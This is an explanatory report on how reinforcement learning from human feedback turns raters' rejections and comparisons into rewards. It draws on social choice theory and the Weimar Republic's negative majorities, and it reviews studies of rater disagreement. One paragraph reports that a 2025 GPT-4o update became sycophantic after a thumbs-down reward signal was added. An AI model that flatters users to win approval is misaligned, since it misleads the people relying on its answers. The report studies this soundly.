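# What human feedback loses when raters only reject a model output

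## What do raters report, and how does it become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads the model's answers and reports that one is better than another, or just that an answer is bad. Developers turn many such reports into a numerical score, called the reward, and then train the model to give answers that score highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can fully describe a good answer in advance but most people can recognise one.

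The verdicts are brief, so they leave things out. A rater who rejects an answer may never say what they wanted instead. Two raters may reject the same answer because they want opposite changes, and the records may not show that they disagree. A rater who picks the better of two answers may think neither is acceptable. How much this distorts the finished model depends on how the verdicts become a reward.

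*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A newer form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, as with tone and style. Other models now supply some of the feedback that people once gave, but outsiders do not know how much of each the leading developers use.

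### From a prompt to a reward

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer proposes a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. Another tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors will have to deal with it.

Both answers can come from the same model, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so running one prompt several times produces different texts. Developers usually start from a model that they have already taught to follow instructions by training it to imitate example answers. In this report, "base model" means that model before any training on raters' verdicts. Developers sample two or more of its answers to each prompt and ask raters to judge them.

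The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who ranked several outputs for each prompt. The rankings used to train the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. Developers often break a ranking into pairwise comparisons, each showing which of two outputs the rater prefers. A ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons.

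The next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra component that returns a single number, r(y), for an answer y to a given prompt. To connect that number with what raters reported, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences relate to scores:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here P(y over z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which converts any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give one half, and the share rises towards 1 as r(y) pulls ahead. For each comparison in which a rater preferred y to z, the fitting procedure charges a loss:

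loss = −log P(y over z)

The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a much higher score, and large when it scores the other answer higher. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

Suppose 100 raters compare the polite email (y) with the blunt one (z), and 70 prefer the polite one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted share is 0.7, which requires a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90 to 10 preference gives a gap of about 2.2, and an even split gives zero. A unanimous preference has no finite solution, because widening the gap always lowers the loss further.

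Only the difference between two fitted rewards has meaning, so a reward can't show whether an answer is acceptable. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the 70 to 30 preference exactly as well as 10.85 and 10, or −10 and −10.85. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that results from training. Some developers shift the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt, but zero then marks an average answer, which may be good or bad.

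### From a reward to a trained model

Developers then train the language model to produce high-reward answers, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − lambda × (divergence from the base model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and lambda sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the language model from drifting away from the kinds of answers that raters judged, because the reward model is reliable only for similar answers. It also reduces the risk that the language model will produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

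If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best solution would have a simple closed form:

trained(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/lambda) / Z

In this formula, base(y) and trained(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and Z makes the trained probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution in small steps. At each step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

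Lambda has a large effect on what happens to a minority view. Suppose the base model was equally likely to write either of the two emails, whose rewards differ by 0.85. With lambda at 1, the trained model writes the polite email 70% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With lambda at 0.5, it does so about 84% of the time. At 0.1, the polite email is roughly 4,800 times as likely as the other, so the answer that 30 raters preferred almost never appears. The base model matters too, because this kind of training cannot produce an answer to which the base model gave zero probability, however high its reward.

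Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the closed form to express the reward of an answer as lambda times the logarithm of trained(y)/base(y), plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on pairwise comparisons, without a separate reward model.

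### Three verdicts that people call rejection

A **lone rejection**, such as a thumbs-down on a single answer, is a negative verdict that names no alternative. Such verdicts are easy to gather from everyday use. *KTO* (2024), which presents a method for training directly on good-or-bad labels, describes these labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, on the reasoning that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release because the model had become noticeably too eager to please. It believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this tendency in check.

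A thumbs-down does not record what went wrong. One student might give the polite email a thumbs-down because it is too long, and another because it explains too little.

Preference datasets conventionally label the two answers in a pairwise comparison "chosen" and "rejected", but the rater may have had no objection to the rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers shown may be correct, or all incorrect. Unlike a rater who gives a thumbs-down, a rater making a comparison indicates a preferred answer. However, that answer is limited to what the developer happened to sample, and it may be far from what the rater would have asked for.

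**Both-bad vote.** Some interfaces let raters reject both answers. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, the buttons are "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model each voter as having a threshold of acceptable quality and rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below it. A "both are bad" vote therefore shows that neither answer was acceptable, which a reward gap can't show. It doesn't record which answer was less bad or what would have been good enough.

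A both-bad vote also depends on the rater's standard, which can change. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked through identifiers based on network addresses. Yet in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so those votes alone would have given little sign that raters were becoming harder to satisfy.

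### Some terms from voting theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine many people's preferences into one outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on this theory when raters disagree. A small invented example can introduce the theory's vocabulary. Ten raters consider three emails to the professor: A is a one-line apology with a new date, B adds a sentence of explanation, and C is a long account of the student's difficulties.

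| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |

The table is a preference profile, the full list of everyone's rankings. A ballot is the format people use to report their preferences, and it usually reveals only part of the profile. If each rater names a favourite, A wins by six votes to four. If each rater instead vetoes the email they like least, C receives six vetoes, A four, and B none.

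A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Here it is email A, which beats both B and C by six to four. An option's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. A scores 0.6, since 60% prefer it to either rival. B scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. C scores 0.2. B therefore has the highest Borda score, although A is the Condorcet winner.

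The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the disagreement over which option should win back to Borda and Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and describes it as unsettled. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting methods produce three different rankings of the same three options. This matters for language models because a Bradley–Terry reward model, under ideal conditions, ranks answers by their Borda scores.

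Even a complete set of rankings doesn't show which outputs each rater finds acceptable. The four raters who ranked A last might be content with it or might find it rude. An approval ballot, on which people mark every option they accept, would distinguish these cases.

### How model training differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) notes that an election normally has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas in model training the options are all the texts a model might write, and raters see only samples. An answer that wins among the samples might lose to one that nobody sampled. Which answers are sampled can also change the scores. If the base model had never produced email C, the Borda scores of A and B would be 0.6 and 0.4, and their order would be reversed.

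Each rater judges a small subset of answers, and few raters see any one answer. Dai and Fleisig note that nothing guarantees which raters will judge which answers. When only one rater judges a pair, the verdict is unanimous by default. A split such as 70 to 30 then has to come from pooling verdicts on pairs that the reward model treats as similar, and those verdicts may come from different people judging answers to different prompts.

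An election also ends once it has produced a winner, whereas a reward model must score answers to prompts that no rater has seen. The sizes of its scores matter as well as their order, since the closed form turns a modest gap into a large change in probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores must extend from the sampled raters to a wider population of users. Ouyang and colleagues tested a limited version of this. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers left open how the models would perform with broader groups of users, or on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. They described InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors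 and researchers.

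## Does a rejection count together people who want different things?

A count of rejections can combine raters who want different things, and the count alone doesn't show when this has happened. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to go running with a cold, and 100 raters have views on three possible answers. S is short and blunt: "Yes, if you feel up to it." R is the chatbot's current answer, a yes with a sentence about symptoms that call for rest. L is long and cautious, with a list of exceptions and advice to ask a doctor.

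| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | S | R | L |
| 30 | L | R | S |
| 20 | R | S | L |
| 20 | R | L | S |

Suppose also that each rater gives a thumbs-down to any answer other than their favourite. The developer has released only R, and 60 of the 100 raters reject it. However, 70 raters prefer R to S (the 30 who want L and the 40 who like R best), and 70 also prefer R to L, so R is the Condorcet winner. Replacing it with either of the other answers would please 30 people and disappoint 70, even though the 60 rejections look like a strong reason to change it.

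The 60 rejections come from two groups of equal size. One finds R too wordy and the other finds it too thin, and each would rather keep R than get what the other wants. They want opposite changes, but a count of thumbs-down adds their rejections together. If the developer trains on them, the model learns to avoid R, and nothing in the data indicates what should replace it.

None of the 60 raters made a mistake, since each prefers some other answer to R. But that doesn't mean there is one answer that most raters prefer to R, and here there isn't.

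The number of rejections is the most support any single replacement could have, because with raters this strict, anybody who prefers S to R rejects R. If only 40 raters had rejected R, the developer could have been sure that neither S nor L would beat it. With 60 rejections, the developer can't be sure, because support for S could be anything from 0 to 60. In this example, the actual figure is 30.

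Real raters are probably less strict, and many would accept a second-best answer. If each rater rejected only their least favorite answer, none of the same 100 people would reject R, because R is nobody's last choice. The ceiling no longer holds either, because a rater who accepts R may still prefer S. But the rejection count can still combine opposite complaints whenever some raters in both camps find R not good enough.

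### What verdicts on the other answers add

The developer's mistake was collecting verdicts on R alone. If the same raters judge all three answers by the same standard, S and L each get 70 rejections and R gets 60. The current answer is therefore the least rejected of the three, and its 60 rejections reflect how demanding the raters are as much as any fault in R.

Even when raters see every answer, the tallies can still favour the wrong one. When raters reject everything except their favourite, an answer's rejections equal 100 minus its first choices, so the tallies don't record second choices. Suppose both camps had put R last, with 30 raters ranking S over L over R and 30 ranking L over S over R, while the 40 who like R best stay as they were. The tallies are the same as before, at 60 for R and 70 each for S and L. R is still the least rejected answer, although 60 of the 100 raters now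 prefer both S and L to it.

Pairwise comparisons distinguish the two situations, because a rater who compares R with S judges R against a specific alternative. R wins both of its comparisons by 70 to 30 in the original example, but loses both by 60 to 40 when the two camps rank it last. A Bradley–Terry reward model also reproduces every split in the original example exactly, by scoring R about 0.85 above S and L and giving S and L equal scores.

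Comparisons therefore recover some of the information about what raters wanted instead. For any two answers offered, they show how many people would gain and how many would lose if one replaced the other, though this doesn't extend to answers that the developer never sampled.

They also leave out who disagrees with whom. In a more contented population, 70 raters might put R first and divide evenly over second place, while the other 30 put R last, 15 with S on top and 15 with L. R would still beat both S and L by 70 to 30, and S and L would still tie, just as in the original example. But only 30 people would now want a change, and all of them would welcome either S or L.

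| Population | Reject R | Reject S | Reject L | Prefer R to S | Prefer R to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: each camp puts R second | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both camps put R last | 60 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 raters put R first | 30 | 85 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

A developer couldn't tell the original population from the contented one using the pairwise shares alone. The developer would need the same raters to compare R with both S and L, and records linking each rater's two verdicts. The developer could then see whether the 30 who prefer S to R are the same 30 who prefer L to R.

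The comparisons also don't show whether any of the answers is acceptable. Both-bad votes would help with that, but they wouldn't show which camp each voter belongs to.

### Majorities that could remove a government but not form one

Parliaments face the same problem when they vote on governments. In an ordinary vote of no confidence, members vote on the sitting government without naming a successor, so the majority that removes it may consist of parties with opposite aims. Writers on German history call this a negative majority. The best-known examples come from the Weimar Republic, the German state of 1919 to 1933. Its president appointed the chancellor, who also needed the confidence of the Reichstag, its parliament. *The Weimar Republic*, a short history from the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, describes most governments after 1920 as minority coalitions that depended on other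 parties to tolerate them.

On 17 December 1926, the Reichstag voted by 249 to 171 to remove the cabinet of Wilhelm Marx, a coalition of four parties around the political centre. The Social Democrats, who proposed the motion, objected to the defence minister, Otto Gessler, because the army was secretly building up its forces with help from right-wing groups. The Communists voted with them, and so did the Nationalists, a monarchist party on the right. Time's *Christmas Crisis* called this a "union of enemies" and reported that the Nationalists, by contrast, were annoyed at Gessler's "half-hearted militarism".

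According to Papers Past's *German Politics*, a newspaper report telegraphed from Berlin, the Nationalist leader, Count Westarp, gave another reason in the debate, which was that it was time for a government with a majority in the Reichstag. President Hindenburg had asked him not to vote, because Germany needed a stable government for its negotiations with Britain and France. The Social Democrats also wanted a majority government, but one that included them, and they had made the cabinet's resignation a condition of formal talks. So both parties could call for "a majority government" while meaning different ones.

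The next government took six weeks to form. Stibbe (2020), in *Coalition-Building and Political Fragmentation, 1924–1930*, records that Marx returned as chancellor in January 1927 with several Nationalist ministers, one of whom became deputy chancellor. Gessler remained defence minister until January 1928. The Social Democrats had helped bring down a centrist cabinet and got one further to the right, with the same chancellor and defence minister. The Nationalists did better, although the new coalition held 242 of 493 seats, still short of the majority Westarp had asked for.

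The vote does not prove that the two parties were like the camps in the example of S, R and L, with each preferring the old cabinet to what the other wanted. The Social Democrats probably did prefer it, since they had cooperated with Marx's cabinet until that month. The Nationalists' second choice is harder to infer.

### The constructive vote of no confidence

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, changed the vote of no confidence. Under Article 67, the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, with the votes of a majority of all its members. This is called the constructive vote of no confidence, and at least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the election. The Bundestag's *German parliamentarism* attributes the Basic Law's safeguards for stable majorities to experience under the Empire and the Weimar Republic. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes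 to the Judgment of 25 August 2005* (2005) states that Article 67, together with the articles on electing a chancellor and on confidence votes, is meant to create a viable government.

The rule works well on the original 100 raters. Motions to replace R with S or with L would each get 30 votes, so R would stay. If both camps had put R last, either motion would pass with 60. Under the same rule in December 1926, the Social Democrats would have had to name a chancellor the Nationalists would also vote for.

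According to Duitsland Instituut's *Konstruktives Mißtrauensvotum*, members of the Bundestag have used the procedure twice. In 1972 the opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, fell two votes short of replacing Chancellor Willy Brandt. Ten years later Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt, after a party in Schmidt's coalition changed sides.

Brandt survived the 1972 attempt but no longer had a reliable majority, and he broke the deadlock by deliberately losing a confidence vote so that new elections could follow. The drawback of requiring a successor is that it can keep a government in office when most members oppose it. Applied to chatbot answers, this rule would protect an answer that all 100 raters considered useless, as long as they disagreed about what should replace it.

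An extreme case comes from September 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen was governing through presidential emergency decrees. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, notes that the elections that July had left no possible majority coalition. When the Communists moved a vote of no confidence, the Nazis and all but two of the other parties supported it. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology of the period, puts the votes in favor at 512 of the 560 counted. These parties could not have agreed on a chancellor, so a constructive rule would have blocked the motion and hidden the fact that more than nine in ten of those voting opposed Papen.

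### What historians dispute

Stibbe counts 21 Weimar governments under 13 chancellors between 1919 and 1933. The usual explanation of Article 67 is that negative majorities caused this instability and the new rule cured it. Historians disagree about how much of the instability came from votes of no confidence.

Between June 1924 and March 1930 Germany had six cabinets, and such votes brought down two of them. Hans Luther's fell in May 1926 in a dispute over which flag German consulates and trade missions should fly, and Marx's fell that December. An earlier Luther cabinet ended because the Nationalists withdrew over the Locarno Treaties, in which Germany accepted its new western borders. Two more cabinets ended after elections, and the last broke up from within. A constructive rule would not have prevented those four endings, because it doesn't stop a party from leaving a coalition or a chancellor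 from resigning.

In *Die Bedeutung parlamentarischer Vertrauensregelungen* (1981), a legal study of confidence rules, Edmund Brandt accepts that the drafters of West Germany's 1949 rule wanted to protect governments from negative majorities. But he complains that earlier writers had often failed to establish how far the Weimar article on no confidence contributed to the fall of governments, and adds that people were still arguing over whether the 1949 rule had proved its worth. West Germany also had a more stable party system than Weimar, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate.

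Other accounts emphasise different causes. *Decision of the German Federal Constitutional Court of 25 August 2005*, a commentary on the ruling, blames the Weimar president's power to dissolve parliament with few legal limits. The Bundestag's history stresses that parties were closely tied to particular social groups and reluctant to compromise.

Stibbe considers the picture of a paralysed parliament one-sided, and associates it with conservative critics writing in West Germany around 1960. Policies and ministers often outlasted cabinets. Gustav Stresemann, for example, remained foreign minister from 1923 to 1929 while governments changed. The parties also cooperated well enough to pass major legislation, including a 1927 law on unemployment insurance.

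This dispute is about why Weimar governments fell. It doesn't change the fact that parties with opposite complaints combined against a cabinet in the 1926 vote. Contemporaries could see this because the members belonged to known parties and explained themselves in debate. A developer with 60 anonymous thumbs-downs doesn't know which groups the raters belong to or why they objected.

A parliament can install only one government at a time, but a developer can have a chatbot answer different people differently. If the chatbot gave S to the 30 raters who want S, L to the 30 who want L, and R to everyone else, all 100 would get their favourite. That requires knowing who wants what, or at least asking, and a developer who sees only a rejection has no reason to ask.

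### When merging does no harm

Adding up rejections is harmless when everyone rejects an answer for the same reason and wants the same fix. If R gave the wrong dose for a medicine, the 60 raters who rejected it would presumably all prefer a version with the right dose, and the developer could treat their rejections as 60 votes for the correction. Raters who share a complaint may still want different fixes, since both camps in the original example might say that R is "the wrong length".

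Counting rejections together is also harmless when the replacement is obvious. Kang's *Voting as veto* distinguishes affirmative preferences, for an option, from negative preferences, against one. Someone might have voted for Barack Obama in 2008 because they were enthusiastic about him or because they disliked John McCain. In a two-candidate race, the difference doesn't affect the result, because a vote against one candidate amounts to a vote for the other. Similarly, raters who reject "yes" as the answer to a strictly yes-or-no question must want "no". Once a third answer is possible, as with the question about running with a cold, a rejection no longer shows which answer the rater wants.

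Raters with different favourites can still safely be counted together if enough of them would accept each other's choice. In the original example, 30 raters like S best, so S would beat R if more than 20 of the 30 who want L also preferred S to R. A developer who has only the 60 rejections cannot tell whether none or all of those 30 do.

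## Do raters really want different things, or are they just inconsistent?

Raters do both, but most preference datasets can't show how much of each they contain, because each rater usually judges an answer only once. In the example of running with a cold, we assumed that every rater had a settled favourite. If the 60 who rejected R would have judged it differently on another day, there would have been no stable groups with different preferences, and adding up the verdicts would have lost very little. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Merging verdicts hides a conflict only when the disagreement is signal.

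### What raters disagree about

The most detailed evidence of real differences between raters comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the individual verdicts behind two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. Most of the prompts came from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences from those scores, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant.

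A pair counted as divided if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides had significant preferences on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

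| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
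| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and made-up or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Raters who disagree over such a pair look much like the groups that wanted L and S.

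Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error, but they inferred the causes from the texts, and their labels matched each other's only moderately well. A large difference in length may be what raters disagreed about, but it doesn't show that any of them would take the same side again. Random slips can also produce many splits. If all four raters on a panel shared one preference but each picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, about 40% of panels would split, which is close to the figure for MultiPref. Slips are a less convincing explanation when raters report significant preferences for opposite outputs.

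Disagreement also varies by subject, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only cause. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers to research questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Comparisons about the arts may be harder, but they also leave more room for taste.

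### How reward models score divided pairs

A Bradley–Terry reward model should give two answers equal rewards when raters split evenly. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. The gap between its scores for the two answers averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on divided pairs, and 1.34 on those where raters had significant preferences on both sides. The gap for these sharp conflicts was therefore closer to the gap for a clear win than to the gap for a tie.

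The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could help a developer find the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured how often a method ranked such a pair as more divisive than a random pair of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority label made little difference.

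Reward models that predicted a spread of rewards for each answer did better. One scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at predicting which answer raters preferred. This is some evidence that the disagreement isn't pure noise, since the text of two answers wouldn't reveal where raters had made random mistakes. But the scores are low, and a model might also do better than chance by detecting pairs that raters find difficult.

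Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a language model as a judge in place of human raters. The model named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters were divided and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the model chose the complying answer 68% of the time.

### What happens when the same rater judges twice

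In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether verdicts express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Some respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important, and some misread the task. Methods for representing diverse preferences can't help if a rater has no preference to represent.

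Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In another case, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and then 54.

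The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges and seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or writing tasks. This is partly because the researchers considered the type of content when classifying each case. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases don't show how common any of these problems is.

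In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

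The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not identify these raters by asking them the same question twice. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of that rater's scores

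A value well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split raters at the median and repeatedly drew panels of five, in which the majority decided whether a prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, those drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

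This measure can make a rater who draws careful distinctions look inconsistent. For example, two PluriHarms prompts ask about a particular school, one about how it records and shares grades and the other about what personal details it keeps on pupils. A rater who considers the first harmless and the second dangerous adds to the variance within a theme, while a rater who marks both as harmful does not. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The reversed verdicts may therefore come from two groups with different views about harm, which is the kind of disagreement that merging hides. Most raters' scores also varied less within themes than the random baseline, so their views had at least some structure.

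*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small but more direct test. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Three days leaves little time for the kind of drift in standards that can happen over months.

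Different raters agree with each other about as often as one rater agrees with themselves. The experts who judged answers to research questions agreed 71% of the time, and in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) new raters matched an older dataset's labels 59% of the time. These figures come from different tasks, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that a developer who has both kinds of data on the same pairs can calculate the lasting part of disagreement from how much more often raters disagree with each other than with themselves.

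### Scores and comparisons often conflict

The form of the question also affects the verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), 13 raters scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small and long outdated model. Preferences derived from the scores matched the direct comparisons only 40.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

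Most of the mismatches were between a tie and a win. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of cases, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement, since each format had different raters. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged in both formats, had a mismatch rate of 58%, so the format probably matters too. In one example, the raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring the answers individually marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

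The choice of feedback format can change which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

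Later work on judging aesthetic quality suggests that such conflicts arise partly because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were more alike when they compared items in pairs. This also makes HelpSteer2's 24% harder to interpret, because two raters who rank the answers in the same order may score them different distances apart.

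Even in direct comparisons, raters often disagree about whether there is a difference worth reporting. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that, among five raters who judged 120 pairs, 63% of disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. A rater who sees a tie doesn't prefer either answer, so this kind of disagreement doesn't mean that raters want conflicting things.

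### What role do raters play?

Whether merging stable disagreements is a loss depends on why developers consult raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters.

In the first, **extension**, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. Coyne puts InstructGPT here because its researchers wrote the instructions and favoured contractors who agreed with them in screening tests. A rater who disagrees with the designers, even sincerely, has made a mistake. Merging the raters' judgments therefore loses nothing the designers wanted to know.

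In the second role, raters give **evidence** about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Averaging works well here because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Sometimes the fact is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. A developer should then keep the percentages, because a 70 to 30 split is the answer and a majority label would erase it.

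In the third role, raters represent the wider population and have **authority** to help decide how the model should behave. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and thinks this role suits politically controversial questions. Averaging is harder to justify here, because there is no correct answer for the average to approach. If 30 representatives want a short answer and 30 want a long one, a medium-length answer isn't a better estimate of what they all want.

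Majority rule may still be a fair way to settle such a dispute. Coyne notes that people often accept it as binding even when they lose, especially if they have other chances to be in the majority. Raters who prefer short answers may not get those chances, since the same preference could put them in the minority on many prompts.

Developers rarely tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standards to apply, and Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater could be consistent and they could still disagree because they read the word differently, so consistent disagreement doesn't prove that people want different things.

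Coyne favours extension for questions of style, on the grounds that designers have a right to decide how their own product talks. Style is also the largest source of disagreement Zhang and colleagues found. If Coyne is right, merging raters' verdicts on style does them no injustice, though it can still be a practical loss for a company that wants users to like its answers.

### How much disagreement could be incompatible wants?

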